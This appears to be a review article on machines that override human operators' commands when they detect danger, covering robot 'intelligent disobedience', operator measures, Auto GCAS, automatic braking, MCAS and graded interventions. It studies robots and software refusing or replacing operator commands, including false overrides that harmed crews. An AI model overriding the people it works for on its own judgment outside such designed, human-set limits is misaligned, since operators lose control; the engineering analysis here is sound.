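# Immediate override of a human operator's commands when danger is detected: effects on the operator and on the mission

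## What an override is, and what is measured in the operator

In the control of robots, vehicles and aircraft, an override occurs when the machine blocks or replaces a command from its human operator. Engineers build overrides into machines to prevent accidents that the operator does not see coming, or sees too late. Suppose a woman in a control room is driving a tracked robot across a building site several kilometres away. The robot's camera shows level ground up to a heap of gravel. There is a trench just before the gravel, but at the camera's height the near edge hides it. She pushes the stick forward. A range sensor low on the robot detects no ground ahead, and the robot stops while she is still pushing. Nothing on her screen has changed, so she cannot tell whether the robot has overridden her command, the battery is flat or the radio link has dropped.

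Remote drivers sometimes miss holes. In one test in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, three reserve soldiers with years of experience each drove an unmanned ground vehicle while also watching a fence for hazards. They missed 6% of the obstacles, all of them pitfalls, which are harder to spot than logs. The pitfalls stopped the vehicle and caused considerable delay. The sample was tiny, but the drivers were experts. Graf, in a dissertation on teleoperated (remotely driven) vehicles, lists delay in the link and a poor grasp of the remote scene among the standing problems of teleoperation.

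Machines that carry out every command they receive also have a poor record. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018) describes one team's entry in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots with finals in 2015. Operator mistakes caused failures for many teams. This team lost ground in its second run when an operator triggered the wrong motion, and its interface had no protection against dangerous commands. The team resolved to anticipate such mistakes in future and suggested that the robot could pause on its own in unforeseen situations.

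### Overrides and their neighbours

The *operator* is whoever drives, flies or directs the machine, on board or remotely. The *danger test* is the rule by which the machine classes a command as unsafe. For the robot at the trench, the rule might be that a command is unsafe if there is no ground within 40 centimetres of the tracks. An *immediate override* comes as soon as a command is classed as unsafe, with no earlier warning, question or partial correction. A *graded intervention* rises in steps, for example from a warning to a question to resistance in the stick to a takeover. A *false override* is an override of a command that was in fact safe. A puddle that sends no echo back to the range sensor could cause one. The *return of control* is the moment and manner in which the operator's commands take effect again.

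An alarm differs from an override because it informs the operator but leaves the command in force. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) found that a visual alert reduced unnecessary interventions by the remote operators of an automated vehicle. Those interventions are the reverse of an override as defined here, because the machine drives and a person steps in. Much writing on automated cars uses "override" for a driver taking the wheel, so it is worth checking whether the person or the machine is being overridden.

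Handing control back to a person is not an override either. Reuth Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) gives the example of a surgical robot that sutures a wound on its own and calls the surgeon back when unexpected bleeding starts. The surgeon gains control, whereas the operator at the trench loses it. A takeover in either direction can be agreed, meaning that the operator starts or confirms it, or imposed, meaning that the machine makes the transfer without the operator's consent.

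A spoken refusal is closer to the border of what counts as an override. *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2017, in *Scientific American*) describes a small humanoid robot that stood near the edge of a table when a person told it to walk forward. Its sonar found no support ahead, so it stayed where it was and told the person why. The person promised to catch it and repeated the command, and the robot stepped off the table into the person's arms. The robot had blocked a command, so this was an override, but the person could lift it by answering. Briggs and Scheutz concede that the robot could sense only that there was a hazard ahead, so a liar could have sent it over the edge. An honest operator could do the same by mistake. The operator at the trench sees level ground on her screen, and she would have reassured the robot in good faith.

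The same two researchers also tested whether a robot's protests change what people command. A robot built a tower of cans and was then ordered to knock it down. When the robot protested, 12 of 23 people left the tower standing; when it complied at once, everyone had it knocked down. A protest can therefore change an operator's mind, at least when nothing is at stake, but this takes time and sometimes fails. An immediate override doesn't require the operator to agree, which is why it is attractive and also, as later evidence on operators will show, why it causes much of its trouble.

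### Intelligent disobedience

The usual model for a justified override is the guide dog. Trainers teach these dogs to obey their blind handlers but to disobey a command that would lead the handler into danger, a skill they call *intelligent disobedience*. *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge* (Mirsky and Stone, 2021) describes a handler who wants to cross a road and does not know that a car is coming. The dog refuses to move, even when the handler says "hop up", the usual command for urging a guide dog on.

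Mirsky and Stone divide the task into five steps that a robot guide would have to master. The robot needs *global objectives*, which are standing aims such as keeping the handler safe. It also needs the *local objectives*, which are what the handler wants right now, usually to get to some place. *Plan recognition* is working out how the handler means to get there, since there may be several crossings nearby. The *consistency check* compares the command with the global objectives, and in this case finds a conflict between moving forward and staying safe. *Mediation* is deciding what to do about the conflict.

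Override is only one outcome of that last step. The robot may stop and wait for the road to clear, lead the handler to a different crossing, or, in the extreme case, set the handler's aim aside altogether. If the plan only fails to serve the handler's aim, the robot can ask for clarification or explain the mismatch. It should disobey only when talking fails or a strict safety objective is at stake. Mirsky and Stone would score a robot partly on the share of conflicts it resolves without disobeying. They also want the strength of the intervention to fit the situation, so a handler who drifts toward the edge of the pavement calls for a different mechanism from one about to walk in front of a car.

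Compared with this scheme, the robot at the trench is crude. It has one global objective and a consistency check, and it goes straight from there to the most drastic form of mediation. It doesn't estimate where the operator is going. The robot is fast and needs little computation because it skips the two steps that require a model of what she wants, but without them it can only stop her, not offer her a way round. Mirsky and Stone want a robot to have enough confidence in both kinds of objective before it overrides anyone. Most overrides in service would fail that standard, and it isn't obvious that they should have to meet it when the trench is half a metre away.

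The five-step scheme also barely covers how an override is carried out or what happens afterwards. Mirsky and Stone acknowledge this in a second paper from that year, *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics* (2021), which compares their steps with an older account by Alexandra Coman and David Aha of "rebel agents", artificial agents that may refuse goals or oppose the behaviour of others. Coman and Aha include both the execution of the rebellion and a stage after it. Mirsky and Stone add that a guide robot that changes the route should do so in a way its handler can understand and accept. The return of control and the operator's reaction to the override are therefore among the things the five steps barely cover.

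A robot can have grounds to disobey even when no person is in immediate danger. The second paper gives the examples of a drone whose operator steers it into a wall, where only the drone is at risk, and a wheelchair that should slow down on a congested road before any danger is immediate. *Rebellion and Disobedience as Useful Tools in Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2022) goes further, with an example in which the worst possible outcome is a misplaced tile. A handheld robot helps its user lay red and black tiles in a pattern, and when the pattern needs no more black tiles, the robot refuses to place another and gestures toward the correct action.

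Mirsky has since arranged disobedience on a scale from 0 to 5, which extends the levels of vehicle automation. At level 0, a machine only seems to disobey because it has misread an instruction. At level 1, it supports a person who makes the final decision, as automatic spelling correction does. At level 2, it ignores a command. Mirsky places both the dog that will not cross and the teleoperated robot that detects a hazard unknown to its operator at this level. At level 3, it takes control for a limited time, as the dog does when it pulls its handler away from an obstacle. At level 4, it breaks the constraints on its own operation, as when a warehouse robot leaves its fenced area to carry explosives away from a fire. At level 5, it rejects its entire mission. Mirsky finds the top two levels uncommon in current systems.

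An immediate override is at level 2 if the machine blocks a command, and at level 3 if it replaces the command with a manoeuvre of its own. The scale ranks how much authority the machine takes, but not how quickly it takes it. Mirsky writes that a level 2 robot may need to "override or question" a command, which are very different events for the operator. Mirsky also argues that the robot disobeys its user, not its developer, in reply to critics who say a machine cannot disobey because its developers programmed the behaviour. That seems right, and it matters in practice because the developer settled the danger test long before, and the operator may first learn of it when the robot stops.

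Kavyaa Somasundaram and colleagues at Örebro University in Sweden brought the term "intelligent disobedience" into remote control. The university's page on Somasundaram lists three papers from 2023 on intelligent disobedience and operator-caused failures in teleoperation. In a later workshop proposal, *Errors, Mistakes, and Failures in Humans and Robots*, Wallbridge, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) write that such failures arise when the operator gives wrong, ambiguous or incomplete input, misjudges what the robot can do, or uses it outside its intended setting. They often trace these errors to gaps in the operator's mental picture of the system, too much mental load, or too little training. An override can affect the first two of these causes, since it may make the operator's picture clearer or more confused and may reduce the load or add to it. An override that prevents one error could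 therefore lead to another, and finding out whether it does requires measuring the operator.

### Measuring situation awareness

The human-factors engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next. At the trench, the first level is noticing that the robot has stopped although the stick is forward, the second is understanding that it stopped because there is a hole, and the third is foreseeing that a left turn will run along the edge and set off another stop. An operator can easily have the first without the others, and an override with no explanation makes this more likely. Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, treat an operator's situational awareness as conscious knowledge, so one can ask the operator about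 it.

Endsley's own instrument is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter freezes the simulation at moments the operator cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks questions such as where the robot is, why it stopped and what will happen if the operator presses forward again. The experimenter then scores the answers against the true state of the simulation, so operators get no credit for confidence. SAGAT requires a task that can be frozen, which rules out most field work. It also tests memory, so it underrates an operator who didn't memorise a fact but knew exactly where to find it on the display. Repeated questions also change what operators pay attention to. After two freezes with a question about trenches, they start looking for trenches.

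The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) avoids the freeze by having operators rate themselves after the run. The full form has ten scales in three groups: demands on attention, supply of attention, and understanding. The score is understanding − (demand − supply). Self-ratings cannot measure what people don't know they missed, so an operator who never learns of the trench may rate her understanding as excellent. The score can also be misleading in studies of overrides, because a machine that steps in may leave the operator with less to attend to, which lowers demand and raises the score even if she understands no more than before.

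### Measuring workload

Workload is how much of the operator's mental capacity the task takes up. The most familiar instrument is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire with six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and the operator's opinion of how well the task went. In the original version, the operator also picks which scale contributed more to the load in each of the 15 possible pairs. Each scale's weight *w* is the number of times the operator picked it, and the overall score is the sum of *w* × rating, divided by 15. Many researchers skip the weights and take the plain average of the six ratings.

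A single score for a whole run hides short events. If the override lasts two seconds in a ten-minute drive, the operator has to remember it and judge how much it should count. An average score can also hide opposite changes in its component scales. Suppose an override system lowers mental demand by 20 points and raises frustration by 20. With equal weights, the average stays the same, though the operator's experience has changed a good deal. This alone is reason enough to report the scales separately.

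A secondary task measures load without asking operators to rate it. For example, the operator drives while also pressing a button whenever a light comes on, and slow or missed presses suggest that driving leaves little spare capacity. This works only if operators put driving first, and some let it slip to keep up with the lights. The lights also add load that the real job may not contain. If no light comes on in the seconds after an override, the task provides no data for that period.

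Heart and eye measures run continuously, so they can record the operator's response at the moment of an override. Mental effort tends to raise heart rate, reduce its beat-to-beat variation and widen the pupils. Ramos and Sagar (2026) recorded pupils, gaze and EEG (electrical activity of the brain) while people steered a remote robot through a cutting task. Showing several camera views in one window promoted visual attention, and people preferred it to separate windows, but mental workload did not change significantly. A study that recorded only one of these measures would have missed that they can differ. These signals also don't identify what caused them. Pupils respond to light as well as effort, and heart rate rises when people are startled, as an operator may well be when a robot stops abruptly. Gaze shows where a person looked, but not what they understood.

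### Measuring trust

Trust in automation is the operator's willingness to rely on the machine. It is calibrated when it matches the machine's real reliability, so a high trust score isn't always good. An operator who fully trusts a system that makes a false override every few minutes trusts it too much. In trust questionnaires, people rate how far they agree with statements about the system, such as that it is dependable or that they are wary of it. These ratings measure an attitude, usually after the run, and people don't always act on their attitudes.

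The alternative is to watch what people do. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed an automated aid's recommended manoeuvre on 75.3% of trials when the recommendation was right and on 56.6% when it was wrong. The difference was statistically significant, so they were not following the aid blindly. These figures mix trust with agreement, because someone who would have chosen the same manoeuvre anyway also counts as having followed the aid. The method is harder to apply to immediate overrides, because the operator has no advice to accept or reject, and the robot stopping does not show that she trusted it to stop. Her reliance shows only in what she can still choose, such as whether she switches the function off, or drives closer to edges because she expects the robot to stop in time.

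### Equal missions

Mission performance is how well operator and machine do the joint task: whether they succeed, how long they take, what they damage, and how many targets they find. It is usually the easiest thing to record. *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control* (Bruemmer, Few and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments on indoor search with robots of varying autonomy, which measured operator workload and error as well as performance. One reason to measure effects on the operator too is that performance can improve while situation awareness gets worse. In *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025), the task went more efficiently and with less workload when the robot, rather than the operator, initiated changes in its level of autonomy, but the operators' situation awareness was worse.

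*Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary by the consulting firm OwnYourAI, describes an experiment in which 40 people performed a simulated underwater navigation task with a robot. One version of the robot corrected the operator's errors automatically, and the other stepped in and then offered a choice. Neither caused a detectable loss of performance, but participants generally preferred the choice and were uncomfortable with abrupt, unexplained takeovers. Judging two designs equally good because they finish the mission equally well assumes that the operator is as fit to drive after the override as before it.

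## How an immediate override works, from detection to return of control

The software behind an immediate override runs continuously in a loop, many times a second. In each cycle, the robot at the trench measures its own speed and the ground ahead, predicts where the operator's latest command would take it, and applies the danger test to that prediction. If the command passes, it goes to the motors unchanged. If it fails, the robot switches to a safe action, holds it until the danger is over, and then returns control. Mirsky calls this a reflexive override, as opposed to mediation.

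### The switching rule

The rule at the centre of the loop is to use the operator's command if its predicted outcome is safe, and otherwise to use a backup action. A lot depends on what "safe" means here. A robot moving at 2 m/s one centimetre from the edge has not fallen yet, but no command can save it. The test therefore has to check that the backup would still work after the operator's command has run for one more cycle. Let *u* be the operator's command, *b* the backup action, and *x′* the state that the model predicts after one more cycle of *u*. The rule is then:

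send *u* if *b* can still keep the machine safe from *x′*; otherwise send *b*.

If the machine starts in a state from which the backup works, each cycle leaves it in another such state. The backup therefore always works, provided that the sensors and the model are right.

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the engineering idea behind this rule in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). In his Simplex architecture, a complicated controller normally runs the machine because it performs well. Engineers cannot prove that it will never fail, so they add a simple controller that they can check thoroughly, and a monitor that switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state it could not recover from. In an override, the operator takes the place of the complicated controller. Because there is a trusted backup, the design does not require proof that she will never make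 a mistake, which nobody could provide.

The same arrangement can monitor software. Sandboxx's *Complete the mission or follow the rules?* describes a US Air Force test in which engineers gave a small unmanned plane a flight path that would take it out of its permitted airspace. A separate program sat between the onboard autonomy and the aircraft. Each time the plane came close to the boundary, that program disengaged the autonomy and sent the plane to a preset point.

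Choosing the backup is easy for a slow ground robot, because standing still is nearly always safe. A car that stops suddenly on a motorway may be hit from behind, and an aeroplane can't stop in flight. For these machines the backup is a manoeuvre with its own risks, so a false override can cause harm as well as delay.

If control returns as soon as a command passes the safety test, the robot can keep moving toward the danger. Suppose the robot has stopped short of the trench and the operator, who still sees level ground, keeps the stick forward. A robot at rest needs almost no distance to stop, so one more cycle of forward motion passes the test. The robot moves ahead, fails the test, stops, and repeats this in small jerks toward the edge. A designer can prevent this by requiring a larger margin for release than for the stop, or by making the operator centre the stick first. Neither measure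 needs to block a command to reverse, which is safe from the start. A robot that ignores every command for five seconds after a stop is easier to build, but it keeps the operator from backing away during that time.

### Immediate does not have to mean early

How far ahead the robot must look follows from its speed *v*, its braking deceleration *a* and the delay *t* between detecting the danger and applying the brakes. The stopping distance is

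*d* = *v*²/(2*a*) + *vt*.

A robot that travels at 2 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and has a delay of 0.2 seconds covers 0.4 m before braking starts and another 1.0 m while braking, so it needs 1.4 m to stop. It would need 0.45 m at 1 m/s and 2.85 m at 3 m/s. A fixed distance threshold that is safe at one speed can therefore be too short at a higher one. The 40-centimetre rule suggested earlier for the trench would protect this robot only up to about 0.9 m/s.

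"Immediate" can mean that an override has no stages or that it comes early, and these are separate design choices. If the range sensor detects the trench from 5 m away while the robot is moving at 2 m/s, the robot could stop at once, with 3.6 m to spare, or carry on for 1.8 seconds and brake at the last point where it can still stop in time. Both are immediate overrides, since neither has stages.

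Waiting gives the operator 1.8 seconds to stop or turn on her own, which would make an override unnecessary. But it also uses up the margin for error. If loose gravel cuts the braking to 1.5 m/s², the robot needs about 1.73 m to stop, so if it waited until it was 1.4 m from the edge, it will go over.

A machine can also compute how long it can safely wait for the operator. Tabassum and Bai (2021), in *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control*, considered a drone that meets another aircraft while its pilot is controlling it over a link whose round trip can take from 0.2 to 10 seconds. Their software models the encounter in one-second steps, and at each step the drone either waits for the pilot or starts its own evasive manoeuvre. Waiting carries a penalty that depends on how close the other aircraft could come, given the probabilities of its turns, climbs and changes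 of speed. Solving the model in advance gives a waiting time for every combination of distance, height, speed and heading. If the pilot's command arrives during the wait, the software builds an avoidance manoeuvre that keeps as much of the pilot's intention as it can.

In 10,000 simulated encounters, the drone used the pilot's commands 15.81% more than with its standard avoidance system alone, and the waiting caused no near collisions. Where the software blended commands, it carried out the manoeuvre the way the pilot preferred in 84% of cases. The simulations involved no human pilots, and the other aircraft moved according to the same kind of assumptions that went into the map. The results show that an early override can be unnecessary even over a slow link, but they don't show how a real pilot would respond to a drone that may or may not wait.

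### Why most overrides can be false

Even an accurate danger test can produce mostly false overrides, because dangerous commands are rare. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and the test detects 99% of the dangerous commands but wrongly flags 0.5% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 commands, the robot stops for 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 500 of the 99,900 safe ones. The operator experiences roughly 600 overrides, and only one in six is warranted.

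With *p* for the share of commands that are dangerous, *h* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the warranted share is

*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% increases the share of overrides that are warranted only from 16.5% to 16.7%. The designer has to cut the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to about 0.1% for half the overrides to be warranted, and to about 0.01% for nine in ten to be.

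Requiring several detections in a row reduces false alarms. If the robot checks ten times a second and needs three detections, a stray echo will rarely stop it. But the two extra checks take 0.2 seconds, which adds 0.4 m to the stopping distance at 2 m/s. They also don't prevent false alarms from puddles, which look like holes on every check.

A system can still be useful when only a small share of its stops are warranted. If a false stop delays the robot by three seconds and a fall would destroy it, five false stops for each true one may be well worth it for the mission. But the operator has to deal with all six, and often can't tell at the moment of a stop whether it is warranted.

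### Ground collision avoidance in aircraft

The best-known immediate override in aviation is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force installed on F-16 fighters in 2014 and on the F-35 in 2019. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, developed it with Lockheed Martin. The system locates the aircraft by GPS, compares its projected path with a digital map of the terrain, and starts an automatic recovery "at the last instant" when one can still avoid the ground. The override is late by design because fighter pilots fly low and dive steeply on purpose, and an earlier trigger would interrupt ordinary work. It takes control with no prior stage of resistance or negotiation.

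Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that Auto GCAS has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014 and can prevent 98% of such crashes. The count of saves excludes pull-ups that pilots didn't need. Sandboxx recounts that in the early years, pilots irritated by these pull-ups switched the system off, as discussed in the later section on trust.

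In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) worked out for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) how small civilian aircraft could carry a similar system. They list three requirements in order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. After the system detects a threat, it shows a visual alert just before the controls move. This alert is silent because a sound would itself become a nuisance. The autopilot then climbs and turns away from the terrain while the system gives visual and audible warnings. The silent alert makes the civilian design slightly less than immediate under the strict definition used here, though a disoriented pilot may not notice the alert.

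The pilot must be able to disconnect the system and take manual control at any moment. The warning stays on as long as the terrain is a threat, even after a disconnection, so that a pilot who disconnected the system by mistake can notice. LeClair and colleagues describe several options for returning control after an override. The autopilot can stay on in an ordinary mode until the pilot switches it off, disengage and return control to the pilot, or go back to its state before the override. The choice matters because a pilot who was disoriented seconds earlier may cause another emergency if given control as soon as the aircraft clears the terrain.

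LeClair and colleagues separate two kinds of false override. In a *nuisance activation*, the system works as designed but acts unnecessarily, usually a little early and for predictable reasons. An *erroneous activation* comes from a fault, such as an error in the terrain map, and can put a safe aircraft in danger. They would allow one nuisance activation per 1,000 flight hours in cruise at least 1,000 feet above mountainous ground. For erroneous activations that create a risk of collision, they would allow one per 100,000 hours in cruise and one per 10,000 hours near airports.

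In 2019, the FAA's baseline for small private aircraft was 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours. At that rate, a system that only just met the nuisance limit would make about 100 unneeded pull-ups for every fatal accident of any kind. The comparison is rough because accident rates in the mountains differ from the average, but it shows that when danger is rare, false alarms can far outnumber real dangers in actual designs as well as in hypothetical robots.

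LeClair and colleagues judge whether such a system is worth having by its *risk ratio*, a measure borrowed from systems that prevent mid-air collisions. It is the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it, so a ratio below one is an improvement. The numerator includes collisions that the system was never designed to prevent, those it tried and failed to prevent, and those it caused. If 100 collisions would happen without the system, and with it there are 10 of the first type, 5 of the second and 2 of the third, the ratio is 0.17. The measure is sensible, but it counts only collisions, so an override that leaves the pilot confused doesn't affect the ratio unless the confusion leads to a collision.

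The team also flew the design for 61.3 hours in an experimental aircraft. The design avoided the terrain in re-creations of real accidents, with few nuisance activations, and the flights exposed critical deficiencies in the software. Sixty hours is too little flying to establish a rate of one in 1,000, let alone one in 100,000. LeClair and colleagues accept that only large numbers of simulated flights can do that.

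### Automatic braking in cars

Automatic emergency braking is the most common override in daily life. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, defines it as a system that detects an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver has not done so, or adds force if the driver is braking too gently. It fully overrides the driver only when the driver is pressing the accelerator. If the driver is doing nothing, it has no command to override, and if the driver is already braking, it strengthens the command.

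Most of these systems are not immediate overrides either. US rules require a collision warning alongside the braking, so the system normally warns the driver first and brakes if the driver does not respond. At short range the warning and braking may come almost together, which feels to the driver close to an immediate override.

Drivers can often cancel automatic emergency braking. UN Regulation No. 152, which covers these systems in many countries outside the United States, lets carmakers accept any positive action that shows the driver is aware of the emergency, such as flooring the accelerator or using the indicator. This lets drivers quickly end a false override, but a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake can also cancel the braking by flooring it.

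Automatic braking has a strong record of preventing crashes. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), a study by US carmakers and the regulator, linked the equipment lists of 98 million vehicles to police reports from 16 states. Cars with automatic braking ran into the vehicle in front 49.1% less often than cars without it, and the reduction was 55.3% for crashes with moderate or worse injuries. The overall reduction rose from 44% with older versions to 53% with newer ones. The reduction for crashes with pedestrians and cyclists was much smaller, at 8.5%.

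Every car with automatic braking in that study also had the collision warning, so the figures measure only their combined effect. The data also show only whether a car left the factory with the system. Some drivers will have turned it off, which probably makes the estimate too low. The results for lane systems give some indication of how well warnings work alone. Cars that only warned of a lane departure ran off the road about as often as cars without the warning, while cars that also steered back ran off the road 5.3% less often.

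False activations are harder to count because drivers don't file police reports when a car brakes unnecessarily. Automotive Fleet lists complaints of unexpected braking from owners of certain Tesla, Honda and Mazda models. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) covers the largest case. NHTSA had 300 reports when it opened the investigation in 2022. After Tesla changed its software, the number fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case in July after finding that the slowing did not bring following vehicles close enough to cause a collision. Some of the reported slowing may have had causes other than emergency braking, and only a fraction of events lead to complaints. Still, a fall of this size suggests that software changes can prevent many false activations without removing emergency braking.

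In the United States, nearly all new cars now have automatic braking, although no rule yet requires it. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from IIHS, an insurer-funded safety institute, reports that 20 carmakers have completed a voluntary commitment covering vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. The commitment sets a low standard, which a car can meet by slowing by 10 mph in a single test at 12 or 25 mph.

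The federal standard, which NHTSA issued in 2024, is far stricter. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a car must avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. It must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian, by day and in the dark. NHTSA expected the standard to save at least 360 lives a year. Carmakers challenged it in court, where the case has been on hold since February 2025. Their trade association predicted that the standard would "endlessly" frustrate drivers.

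Most carmakers have until September 2029 to meet the US automatic emergency braking mandate. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (24 November 2026) proposed moving the deadline to September 2031 because current systems do not reliably avoid contact at high speed or in poor light. It also asked for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking. A safety group quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. Both sides have a point about the danger test. At 90 mph, the car must decide to brake while the obstacle is still far away and the sensor data are poor, which is when false activations are hardest to avoid.

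### When the operator cannot respond

Unlike a warning, an override works even when the operator does nothing or does the wrong thing. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes a cockpit video of a pilot who had passed out while the aircraft headed for the ground. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up. The pilot would not have heard a warning, and a system that required consent would not have acted before the crash.

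Operators who are awake can also fail to respond as designers expect. Air Freight News' *Pilots mishandle mid-air crash warnings, European report finds* reports that Eurocontrol, the European air-traffic body, examined 1,184 cases in which a collision-avoidance system had alerted airline pilots. Only 38% followed the correct procedure, even though they were trained professionals with an instruction in front of them. A wrong response is not the same as a near collision, but the figure makes it hard to assume that a warning will produce the right action.

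There may also be too little time for a human to respond. LeClair and colleagues cite the practice of US Air Force test teams, who class a dive as high risk when the pilot has less than 2.5 seconds to react and require an automatic recovery system below 1.5 seconds. These limits assume an alert test pilot who expects the manoeuvre. For a disoriented private pilot, LeClair and colleagues would accept an override with 4 to 10 seconds left.

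Warnings also have a good record, however. NBAA (2026), the US business-aviation association, credits terrain warnings with a 98% reduction over two decades in airline accidents of the kind that Auto GCAS prevents. Airlines have two pilots, strict procedures and regular simulator training, and they seldom fly near mountains except to land. The warnings have done less for small private aircraft, where, according to LeClair and colleagues, pilots often ignore or disable the ones that go off too readily. The case for immediate override is therefore strongest where the operator has little time and no colleague to catch a mistake, which is fairly close to the situation of the remote driver at the trench.

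An unnecessary takeover can also be harmless if the operator can end it. In December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado, and its Autoland system, which can land the aircraft without a pilot, engaged automatically. AIN (2026), an aviation magazine, reports that the two pilots had put on their oxygen masks and stayed conscious. They chose to leave Autoland on, and it landed the aircraft.

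### MCAS: a wrong sensor and no lasting return of control

The Boeing 737 MAX accidents show what can happen when a system wrongly detects danger and the operator cannot permanently end its override. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too high. Boeing added it to make the aircraft handle as the certification rules require. It was more a handling aid than an emergency system, but on two flights it repeatedly overrode pilots who were trying to climb.

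MCAS activated when a single angle-of-attack sensor gave a high reading with the flaps up and the autopilot off. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS did not compare their readings. It turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. The pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control column. Five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS could start again if the reading was still high, and each new activation could turn the stabiliser further.

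Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. In their final report, Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, traced the false reading to a replacement sensor miscalibrated by about 21 degrees. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times and kept the aircraft in the air. He then passed control to the first officer, who trimmed for shorter periods, and the nose-down movements accumulated until the aircraft dived. Neither pilot knew MCAS existed, because the manuals did not describe it. Pulling back on the column, which stops a runaway stabiliser on earlier 737s, had no effect on MCAS. A different crew had encountered the same fault on the previous flight, switched off the trim motor and landed safely.

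Pilots had been told about that switch before Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. According to the Ethiopian investigators, the crew used it. The aircraft was by then flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand. They restored electric power to the trim, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian and US investigators disagree on why the sensor failed, and the Americans favour a bird strike. In either case, MCAS could not have recognised the failure because it had nothing to compare the reading with.

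Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted activation within about three seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the simulator tests behind this assumption left out the other alarms a failed sensor sets off. On the real flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall and the instruments gave conflicting speeds and heights, while the nose kept dropping. The pilots had to work out which of several apparent emergencies was real, and the override left them too little time to do so.

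The FAA let the aircraft fly again in 2020 after Boeing changed each of these points. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts once for each high reading, and it can no longer move the stabiliser too far for the pilots to hold the nose up with the column. LeClair and colleagues conclude from the case that a designer must show which accidents an override prevents and also account for those it could cause in an aircraft that was never in danger.

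## Graded interventions and the time they need

A graded intervention gives the operator one or more chances to deal with a danger before the machine takes control. Each chance takes time, and a robot moving at 2 m/s gets two metres closer to the trench every second. A graded design is therefore possible only if the sensor detects the danger early enough, and its value depends on how operators respond to the chances they get.

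### The steps from message to takeover

Most graded designs use some of the six steps in the table below. The table describes what the woman driving the robot toward the trench would experience at each step.

| Step | What the operator perceives | What she can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | A line on her map marks a possible edge ahead | Anything; she may not notice the line |
| Warn | A tone sounds and the line flashes | Anything, including driving on |
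| Ask for confirmation | The robot slows and a message asks whether to continue | Confirm, or choose another command |
| Resist through the controls | The stick stiffens as she pushes it forward | Push through with more force |
| Limit or blend the command | The robot moves more slowly than she asks, or on a slightly different course | Reverse or turn away, but not approach the edge at full speed |
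| Take over | The robot stops or backs away whatever she does with the stick | Nothing until control returns, unless she has a cancel button |

The steps are ordered by how much authority the operator loses, not by how much she learns from them. When the stick stiffens, she can feel that something is wrong in the direction she is pushing it. She may learn nothing from a speed limit, because a robot also slows down on soft ground.

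Railways have used graded interventions for decades. The European Train Control System (ETCS) compares a train's speed with the permitted speed. Where the limit is 110 km/h or less, the driver gets a warning at 4 km/h above it. At 5.5 km/h above, the computer applies the service brake, which the driver uses for ordinary stops, on trains equipped for this. At 7.5 km/h above, it applies the emergency brake. Before a stopping point, the system calculates a falling speed curve that gives the driver about four seconds between exceeding the permitted speed and automatic service braking. Railways have time for this because trackside equipment sends the train its limits and stopping points well in advance, whereas the robot has no information about the trench until its sensor detects it.

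Aircraft makers disagree about whether a pilot should be able to override the last steps. In normal operation, an Airbus with electronic flight controls has a *hard* limit and will not bank beyond 67 degrees, however hard the pilot pushes the stick. A Boeing 777 has a *soft* limit. Its control wheel starts to push back at 35 degrees, but a pilot who pushes harder can bank further. Muslim and Itoh (2021), in *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers' Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*, trace the hard and soft steering systems in their car experiments to this difference in aviation.

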